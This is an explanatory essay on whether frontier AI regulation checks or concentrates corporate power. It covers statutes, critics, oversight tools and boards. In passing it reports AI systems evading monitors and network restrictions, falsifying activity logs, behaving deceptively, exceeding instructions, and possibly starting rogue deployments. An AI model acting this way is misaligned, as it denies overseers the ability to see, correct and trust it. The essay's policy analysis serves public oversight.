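# Frontier AI regulation as a democratic check on powerful AI companies

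## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier AI regulation is law aimed at the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, meaning mass death, very large damage, or AI systems that people can no longer control. The first American statutes date from 2025. Opponents and supporters often share the worry that very few people will control a very powerful technology, but they disagree about whether regulation makes this worse. Critics expect safety rules to give control of AI to officials and to the few firms that can afford to comply. Many supporters answer that a few firms already have that control, and that regulation gives the public a say in how they use it.

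### Frontier developers and their decisions

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. In July 2023, researchers from universities, think tanks and industry published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them later wrote in Lawfare that the paper introduced the term "frontier" for highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

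A statute needs a more precise definition than that, and California based its own on computing power. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold. The act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a hospital that buys access to Claude is not a frontier developer. Computing power is only a rough guide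 to danger because it does not measure what a model can do. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's preamble that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover lost jobs or biased hiring decisions, however much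 harm they do. It also excludes anything that results from lawful activity of the federal government, which is relevant to arguments about who holds power.

The dispute concerns a company's decisions about whether to train a model, use it internally, release it, tell anyone about a danger it has found, and withdraw a model that people already use. Internal use is the least visible of these. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company can use a model heavily internally without deploying it, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

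The companies that make these decisions have become very large. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, listed its shares on November 19, 2026 and raised about $81 billion, more than any company before it. It closed its first day of trading valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its leases and other deals also commit it to paying $900 billion for computing and infrastructure over the next several years, with $70 billion of that due within twelve months, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

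Five days after the listing, Mills (2026) reported on a different sort of power in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that those models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Staff are arguing over whether to release future frontier models or keep them for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

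Wealth is the less secure of these two kinds of power. Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and carries $6.2 billion of debt, and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) described a slowdown at Anthropic's main rival. A company can lose money and still possess a model that could do great damage. Who takes part in the decision matters more to this dispute, and in Mills's account the participants are employees, executives and other AI researchers. Her sources are anonymous, but the companies' own replies also suggest that they expect to make these choices themselves. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

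### The charge that safety rules concentrate power

Frontier regulation has been criticised for as long as the term has existed. The 2023 white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, enforced either by a supervisory authority or through a licence that a company would need before releasing, and perhaps before training, such a model. In the same month, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) that these measures could do more harm than the dangers they were supposed to prevent. He had begun the essay as a critical review of the white paper.

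Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a model able to attempt nearly any task will never serve a harmful purpose, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer that must guarantee the safety of the model itself can therefore only keep the model private and sell a narrow, filtered service based on it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. This divides people into two classes. Insiders can alter the full model, study its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output) and use it to build the next model faster, while everyone else gets only the service. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the gap between the classes becomes extreme as well, and Howard thought the insiders might grow stronger than any state. He thought licensing would make this worse, because newcomers would need permission to build anything as good as the established firms already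 have. The board that grants permission would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and the firms would have a strong incentive to capture it.

Howard also doubted that the rules would contain the technology. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, and in 2023 a big company could train its own model for about $100 million. To stop everyone, a government would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. He therefore expected the rules to concentrate power without making the public safer.

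Howard still supported some AI laws. He wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of its development, so that whoever does harm with a model is held responsible. He favoured compulsory disclosure when somebody connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and he wanted developers to publish models openly so that many people could find and fix their faults. He wrote that if progress in AI stalled, the proposed rules would be unnecessary at worst, with perhaps some capture of the regulator. They would be dangerous only if AI became the most powerful technology in history, which is the case that worries advocates of frontier regulation.

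Howard's essay held that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Later events have made that claim a much weaker guide to lawmaking. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Somebody was running those models, so Howard's point still holds logically, but a law that covered only products on the market would not have covered them. His picture of insiders and outsiders is close to what employees of the two companies now describe, but that gap opened up without a licensing board, which is a problem for his argument.

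A July 2026 restatement by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is aimed at the companies themselves. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a few private firms now decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and which lines of research are permissible. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski thinks the deeper mistake was the company's assumption that it had the right to make the decision.

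Konwinski says training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, far above Howard's figure of three years earlier, and notes that universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own research. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money and enough computing power for frontier work, though he admits that it would not match the budgets of the largest companies. A supporter of regulation could agree with most of this essay. Its central remark, that "good intentions are not a governance system", applies to a company's safety policy at least as well as to a regulator.

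Other critics still make this charge against regulation. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, warned in September 2026 that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI promote could create an oligopoly with power over public policy. Lonsdale owns shares in Anthropic, so he stands to gain from such an oligopoly.

### The check argument and its tools

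Supporters reply with the check argument. Frontier developers already hold concentrated power, they argue, because their managers decide how much catastrophic risk everyone else must bear. Regulation reduces that power when it subjects those decisions to public institutions, such as legislatures, agencies and courts, where people outside the companies can contest them.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a version of this argument in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which says that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own commitments. Companies make the argument too. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* bases the case for democratic control of AI on public accountability, independent oversight and the ability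 to correct course through representative government. Some critics see this as a reason for distrust. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) accused Anthropic of trying to write its own laws when it took a draft safety bill to members of Congress. Public opinion is less divided. Eighty percent of US adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, according to a 2026 article in Lawfare, which also criticizes how few people have thought about how to design the regulator. Such a poll is evidence that people want a check, but it can't show whether a particular law would provide one.

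The laws and proposals rely on four main tools:

- Disclosure obliges a developer to report the risks it has found, the precautions it takies and the things that have gone wrong.
- An audit is an examination by someone independent of the developer, who tests whether its reports are true and whether it keeps its promises.
- The power to stop a release lets a public authority forbid a company to release a model, or order it to withdraw one.
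- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its model has caused.

These four tools limit a company's discretion to very different degrees. Disclosure requires the company to share information but lets it decide whether to train or release a model, though managers may decide differently when they know that others are watching. Liability also leaves that decision to the company but makes a bad one more expensive. The power to stop a release gives an official the final decision. It is the closest of the four to the licensing that Howard feared, and much of his criticism does not apply to the other three.

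### Statutes, rules, executive orders and lawsuits

Each tool needs a legal form, and in the United States that form determines who can contest a decision and how easily a later government can undo it.

A statute is a law that Congress or a state legislature passes and the president or governor signs, or that the legislature enacts over a veto. It can bind private companies directly. It stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down, and voters who dislike it can replace the people who passed it. Congress and the states can both legislate on AI. A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating in a field altogether. Both are forms of preemption.

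An agency writes a rule, also called a regulation, under a power that a statute gives it. The rule binds companies as a statute does, but only within the limits of that power. Federal agencies must usually publish a draft, accept comments from anyone, and explain the final version. People or companies that the rule harms can then ask a court to set it aside.

A legislature may delegate very little power. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, provided the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal standard stops meeting that condition, the office must revoke the regulation. The office cannot change the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and sends recommendations to the Legislature,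 which would have to amend the statute to adopt them.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch; governors issue similar orders in the states. No legislature votes on it, and the public usually has no chance to comment beforehand. The president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and most orders tell agencies what to do and place no duties on companies. Some older statutes, however, let the executive make demands of private firms. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used one of them, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to require reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order, also without Congress, on the first day of his second term in January 2025.

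In a lawsuit, a person, company or government asks a court to apply existing law to a particular dispute. If the plaintiff wins, the court can order the defendant to pay money (damages) or to do or stop doing something (an injunction). Judges cannot start a case themselves. In federal court, a private plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, which makes it hard to sue over a catastrophe that may never happen. The judgment generally binds only the parties, although lower courts must follow an appeals court's reading of the law in later cases. A frontier developer can also sue to block a statute, rule or order.

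## The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a company is testing a new frontier model before release. In some tests, the model evades the company's monitors, which are programs that track what a model does and alert staff to anything suspicious. The safety team does not know why this happens or how often it would happen once millions of people were using the model. A rival is about to release something similar, so the managers want to go ahead with the release.

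Something close to this has already happened. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and falsified their activity logs. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

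The check argument is about who should have a say when managers face a decision like this one. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. A few firms make decisions that impose catastrophic risk on everyone.
2. The people who bear that risk have little control over those decisions.
3. Regulation gives public institutions some control over them.
4. Those institutions answer to the public more than the firms do.
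5. The control they gain does not create a larger uncontrolled power.

Conclusion: regulation reduces concentrated power.

### Who relies on which premise

Premise 1 combines a claim about who decides with a claim about danger. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) supports the first claim, saying that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a podcast that he was uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026). On the danger, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI system behave as its developers intend. He also cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher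 put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero need not consider the rest of the argument, which would then concern a power that hardly matters.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article about the white paper of the same name, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) rely on premise 2 when they write that an apartment building gets more public oversight than a frontier model. California and New York have since passed disclosure laws, but Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything it does. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that President Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies did not change this, because it leaves them free to define their own oversight. Customers, employees and investors have some influence without any new law,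 so the premise is that the public has little control, not that it has none.

Advocates make their concrete proposals under premise 3. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing, by qualified third parties, of every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three dangers sooner. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December, Congress had three bills before it that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

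Some writers doubt that such laws would give anyone real control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) dismisses as delusional the hope that democratic institutions can keep Big Tech in check, arguing that modern democracies leave economic power alone by design. Its evidence is that democratic oversight has not reversed economic inequality, but that is a much larger task than stopping a dangerous product. The United States is very unequal, yet the Federal Aviation Administration must still approve a new aircraft before it flies. The researchers Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez raise a more practical doubt in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*. They write that policymakers depend for expertise on the companies they are supposed to regulate, and that those companies decide what outside evaluators may see. An official who cannot tell why the model evaded its monitors has legal authority over it but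 no real control.

Bengio relies openly on premise 4. Someone has to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish, and he thinks it is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy that this should be democratically chosen governments rather than chief executives. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) questions this. Tabarrok expects governments to neglect the risk of a global catastrophe, as they have neglected debt and climate change, because nearly all the harm would fall outside any one country's borders or after the next election. He also expects them to race each other to build military AI.

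A reader, cousin_it, replied that firms care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms look further ahead than politicians do. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has no such reason for restraint. This reasoning applies to damage to the farm itself, but not to damage to the neighbours. The deaths of strangers lower a company's share price only if somebody can make the company pay or customers leave. Tabarrok's point about borders is harder to answer. Everyone on Earth bears the risk, but American institutions are accountable to Americans, so premise 4 is of little use to a Nigerian or an Indian.

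Amodei defends premise 5 by limiting the power he asks for. The government could block a release only because of the four listed risks. He also wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay does not specify them. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, went further in the comments on Tabarrok's essay, writing that some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could develop human-level AI in secret. But another commenter, Richard Ngo, thought that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at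 making AI safe.

The policy researcher Dean Ball rejects premise 5 as it applies to a central regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, which all stand to lose from AI, could each lobby a single agency to hold the technology back. He proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers who opted in would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This divides the regulator's power but somewhat weakens premise 4, because a private certifier answers to the public only through the government that authorised it.

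### One decision under five arrangements

The table returns to the model that evades its monitors and takes each legal tool alone, in its simplest form.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the evasion | Who decides on release | Who can contest the decision | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | Company staff, and outsiders only if somebody leaks it | Managers | Employees, directors and investors, by persuasion or by leaving | Mostly the victims, unless they win an ordinary lawsuit |
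| Disclosure | Staff, and the public or an agency | Managers | Anyone who reads the report can object, but no outsider can stop the release | Mostly the victims, who may use the report as evidence in a lawsuit |
| Mandatory audit | Staff, the auditor and whoever receives the audit report | Managers | The auditor can object but cannot forbid the release | Mostly the victims, who may use the audit as evidence if they can get it |
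| Blocking authority | Staff, the testers and the agency | Managers propose a release and the agency can forbid it | The company, in court; other people only if they can show an injury | Mostly the victims, if the agency lets the release go ahead |
| Liability | Staff, and after an accident the victims and the court | Managers, who know they may have to pay damages | Victims, in court and usually after the harm | The company, if it loses the case and has the money |

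Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Disclosure and audits let outsiders check a model, but only a blocking authority lets them stop it.

However, even if an agency can block releases, a company that thinks the agency was too strict has an obvious injury to take to court, while a citizen who thinks the agency was too lenient usually has none until something goes wrong. The power to block also does nothing for the victims of a release the agency allowed, which is one reason to combine it with liability.

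### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The conclusion that regulation reduces concentrated power can be read in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, decisions about catastrophic risk become more accountable, because people who answer to the public can find out about them, question them or stop them. In the strong sense, power becomes less concentrated across society as a whole.

The first four premises support the weak conclusion but not the strong one. Suppose Congress gave one official the final decision on every frontier release, and the president could dismiss that official at will. The decision to release the model that evades its monitors would be more accountable than it is now, because voters elect the president but not the managers of AI companies. But one office would now make all the decisions that several companies used to make separately, and a president could use it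 to approve the models of friendly companies and delay those of critics. Power would be more concentrated than before, even though premises 1 to 4 would be true.

Premise 5 is meant to exclude this outcome. It must also cover the companies' power, because regulation can increase that as well as the state's. Anderljung and Korinek favour a licensing regime but concede that the burden on frontier developers may concentrate the market, so they want governments to compensate by subsidising smaller competitors and using antitrust law. If compliance costs reduced four developers to two, the survivors could end up stronger than before, even under a timid regulator.

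So the strong conclusion is true only if regulation removes more uncontrolled power than it creates, counting the power of both the agency and the remaining firms. Nobody has a unit for measuring this, and any answer will be a judgement about a particular law. An advocate who only wants managers to answer for their decisions doesn't need the strong conclusion. Answering Howard does require it, because he argued that regulation concentrates power, and it can do that even while making decisions more accountable.

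### Veto power and directive power

Premise 5 is much easier to defend for some powers than for others. Veto power is the power to stop someone from acting, while directive power is the power to tell them what to do.

The managers in the example could release the model now, repair it first, use it only inside the company or delete it. An agency with a veto over releases can rule out the first option, but the managers still choose among the other three. An agency with directive power makes the choice itself. It could order the company to build a model for surveillance, train it on particular data or hand it to the army. An agency with only a veto can do none of these things, and it has no power to use if no company wants to release anything.

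Existing proposals cover both kinds of power. A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu is an example of a veto. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead describes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out most frontier training itself. The paper acknowledges that this would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Under Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal, which was similar, a single United Nations project would do all research on human-level AI, and member countries would vote on each major training run. Advocates can defend such plans on safety grounds, but they can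 hardly say that the plans make power less concentrated.

A broad enough veto can become a power to direct companies. An agency that may block any release for any reason can refuse every version of a model except the one it wants, or offer approval in exchange for a favour. The grounds for a veto therefore matter as much as the veto itself. Amodei's four risks are one way to limit those grounds. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short published list of actions that an outside supervisor could halt: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

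It also matters whether anyone besides the federal government can restrain AI companies. A Senate draft from September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would leave stronger state laws in force, so a state could still restrain a company that federal officials had decided to leave alone.

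Even a narrow veto over releases can widen the gap between insiders and outsiders that worried Howard. If the agency forbids a release, the public is safer from the product, but the company still has the model and can go on using it internally while nobody else has access. A list like that of Rosenbacke and colleagues partly avoids this, because it also covers training and some internal use.

### The present oligopoly or widely distributed AI

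Whether regulation concentrates power depends on what would happen without it. Advocates usually compare a regulated industry with the present one, in which a handful of companies make the decisions. In that comparison, a narrow veto takes some power from people who have a great deal. Howard compared regulation with a world in which many people can build and study powerful models, and relative to that world the same law may seem to keep the oligopoly in place.

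The second comparison is only fair if such a world is likely. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) suggests it may be, because the advantage a company gets from spending more on computing power shrinks over time and cheap models catch up. The paper describes a "governance window" before this happens, when only a few large developers have the most capable systems and regulators can target them. It also accepts that those developers could gain power and influence in the meantime, and that wide access later could help individuals design biological weapons.

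Other writers doubt that power will spread by itself. Asawa and Gonzalez think frontier open models need more data, talent and computing power than private markets will pay for, and that weaker open models would leave the large companies' power intact. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) adds that if using open models profitably takes capital, even good ones may mainly benefit people who already have it. As of late 2026, the cost of training and the strength of the leading companies' unreleased models favour the doubters.

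For the next few years, then, the present oligopoly is the better comparison, which favours the check argument. But a law can outlast the conditions that justified it. Ball points out that a fixed computing threshold covers more models as the frontier advances, and eventually reaches small firms that cannot afford to comply. California's revenue test for "large" developers partly guards against this. A regulator that kept small firms out after the largest firms had lost their lead would concentrate power, even if it had dispersed it at first.

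*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely distributed AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions. If a thousand companies each had a model that evaded its monitors, each company would have less power than today's leading companies, but the public would face risks from a thousand separate release decisions.

### A conscientious company and a hostile government

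In a different version of the example, the managers listen to their safety team and hold the model back until they have repaired it. The government is the dangerous party, because it wants either to use the unrepaired model for surveillance or to punish a company whose executives have criticised it.

This government could use directive power to take what it wants. If it had only a veto, it could not force a release, but it could block the company's next model, however safe, until the managers gave in. Governments do use this kind of power over particular firms. In mid-2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Asawa and Gonzalez called the effect on safety debatable. A debatable effect does not show that the order was hostile, but outsiders might struggle to tell a hostile order from this one.

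Trusting the company is not enough, because its managers may leave or investors may replace them, and the public has no say in who comes next. Republican political theorists object to unchecked power for this reason, even when the people who hold it behave well. An article in Tech Policy Press applies the point to both companies and government. It argues that a safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge is no safety regime, and that a federal review run by intelligence officials and influenced by large technology companies would be no better.

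The case refutes the idea that any government power over AI companies counts as a democratic check. An unlimited veto fails premise 5 here, and if the government can also ignore courts and elections, premise 4 fails too. A veto limited to listed dangers, with written reasons and review by a judge, is harder to abuse because the government would have to invent a danger and defend it in court. The government might still win, or delay the company long enough to ruin it, so the protection depends on how good the judges are and how quickly they rule.

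### A company that discloses everything and decides alone

In another version, the company hides nothing. It publishes the test results, its safety team's objections and the managers' reasons for overruling them, and then releases the model.

The public now knows far more than most companies would tell it, but nobody outside the company has taken part in the decision. Gilad Abiri argues more generally in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar line between answerability, a duty to explain oneself, and accountability, which also requires that a bad explanation can have consequences. By that distinction, this company is answerable but not accountable. A government may be as helpless as the public. Anderljung and Korinek warned in 2024 that it was unclear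 what officials could do if the Commerce Department learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without safeguards.

Disclosure can still lead to control if somebody else has the means to act on it. Amodei supported transparency laws in 2025 partly because he hoped the evidence they produced would help legislators write narrower and better rules later. Customers can leave, and a court can use the published objections against the company after an accident. All of this takes time, and by then it may be too late to withdraw the model. The company can still do so when pressure grows if it offers the model only through its own servers, but if it has published the weights, people will have copied them and legislators can't recover the copies by passing a law.

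## Who can check an AI company without new regulation

Premise 2 of the check argument is that the people who bear catastrophic risk have little control over the companies' decisions. A sceptic can reply that AI companies already answer to many people. Customers can leave, investors can sell, directors can dismiss the chief executive, staff can resign and outside evaluators can publish criticism. The companies have also written their own safety policies, and in September 2026 six of them signed an accord with the president. Regulation has less to add if these checks work well.

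### Customers, competitors and investors

Customers can stop paying a company, and they sometimes get their way, as researchers did when they protested against Anthropic's policy on rival systems. But those researchers used the product and knew what they would lose under the policy. Customers can't boycott a model they have never heard of, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't the company's customers.

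Competition may bring cautious buyers to a safer company, but a company that delays a model for more testing loses sales to one that does not. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models within a single month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Companies could agree to slow down together, but this might break antitrust law, from which Anthropic has asked for relief.

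Investors have more power, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors then bought about $81 billion of shares. They may have thought the risk was small, but even an investor who thought it was substantial had a reason to buy, since shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does to others.

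OpenAI postponed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", in the words of its chief executive, Sam Altman. It was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### Boards and trusts

A board of directors can order managers to stop a training run or a release, and dismiss them if they refuse. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, so the directors look after the shareholders' interests. OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a structure that was supposed to give final authority to someone other than the shareholders.

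OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business in 2023. The directors had a duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. On November 17, the board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. A law firm later concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. But the episode suggests that a board's legal power is a weak check when the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company elsewhere.

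In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. OpenAI's nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated safety terms before allowing the change. Part of OpenAI's internal check therefore exists because public officials already had legal power over a charity. Nearly the same people sat on the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards when the new structure began, which makes the check less independent.

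Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that would in time let it elect a majority of the board. The trustees cannot veto a model release themselves, but they can elect directors who might. They pick their own successors, and the public has no way to remove a trustee who neglects its interests. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

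### Employees who object

OpenAI's staff were able to overrule its board in 2023 because nearly all of them acted together. They used that power to bring back the chief executive, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. A few engineers worried about one particular danger have far less influence.

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An employee whose managers ignore a warning can resign or tell outsiders, but in this case outsiders found out only after the hack.

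### Safety frameworks and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. A framework can require the company to hold back a model, but the company's own managers apply it and can rewrite it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California now makes large developers publish their frameworks, but the developers still decide most of what goes into them.

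Managers sometimes stop themselves, and the best evidence is a model that OpenAI decided not to sell. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and exceeded its instructions without checking back. Gangwar writes that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. OpenAI gave up a valuable product because of its own tests, which is much better evidence of restraint than a published promise.

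But the same company had dismissed its staff's warnings months earlier. The Hugging Face hack and the outcry that followed may explain the difference, which would mean the voluntary check worked only after an accident. The decision was also about release. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but OpenAI still decides what to do with a model it hasn't released.

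The next day Altman said on television that OpenAI was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant "not training a model". That would be a bigger sacrifice than withholding a finished one. Outsiders can't check such a statement unless the company gives them access.

### Outside evaluators and the redacted evidence

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, study their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding, that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. METR was able to publish this finding even though the companies were unlikely to welcome it.

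An evaluator can also find fault with a company's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in a review that May, but only because of other evidence that had since appeared. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other faults, a survey of how staff used the model was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but had no power to make it do so or to delay a model in the meantime.

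By October, Anthropic was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Under the terms the company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

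The first large test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for public control because a company whose models help build better models may move faster than any legislature can follow. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

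Readers could not see much of the evidence behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

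Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could accelerate the race that worries METR. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the conclusions grim, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. Still, Anthropic was choosing which evidence about itself the public could read, two weeks before it sold shares to the public. Its stated reason may be the whole reason, but nobody can confirm this without reading the redacted passages.

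Details can get lost when a company writes its own summary, as an earlier report shows. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a calmer impression than the private figures would have.

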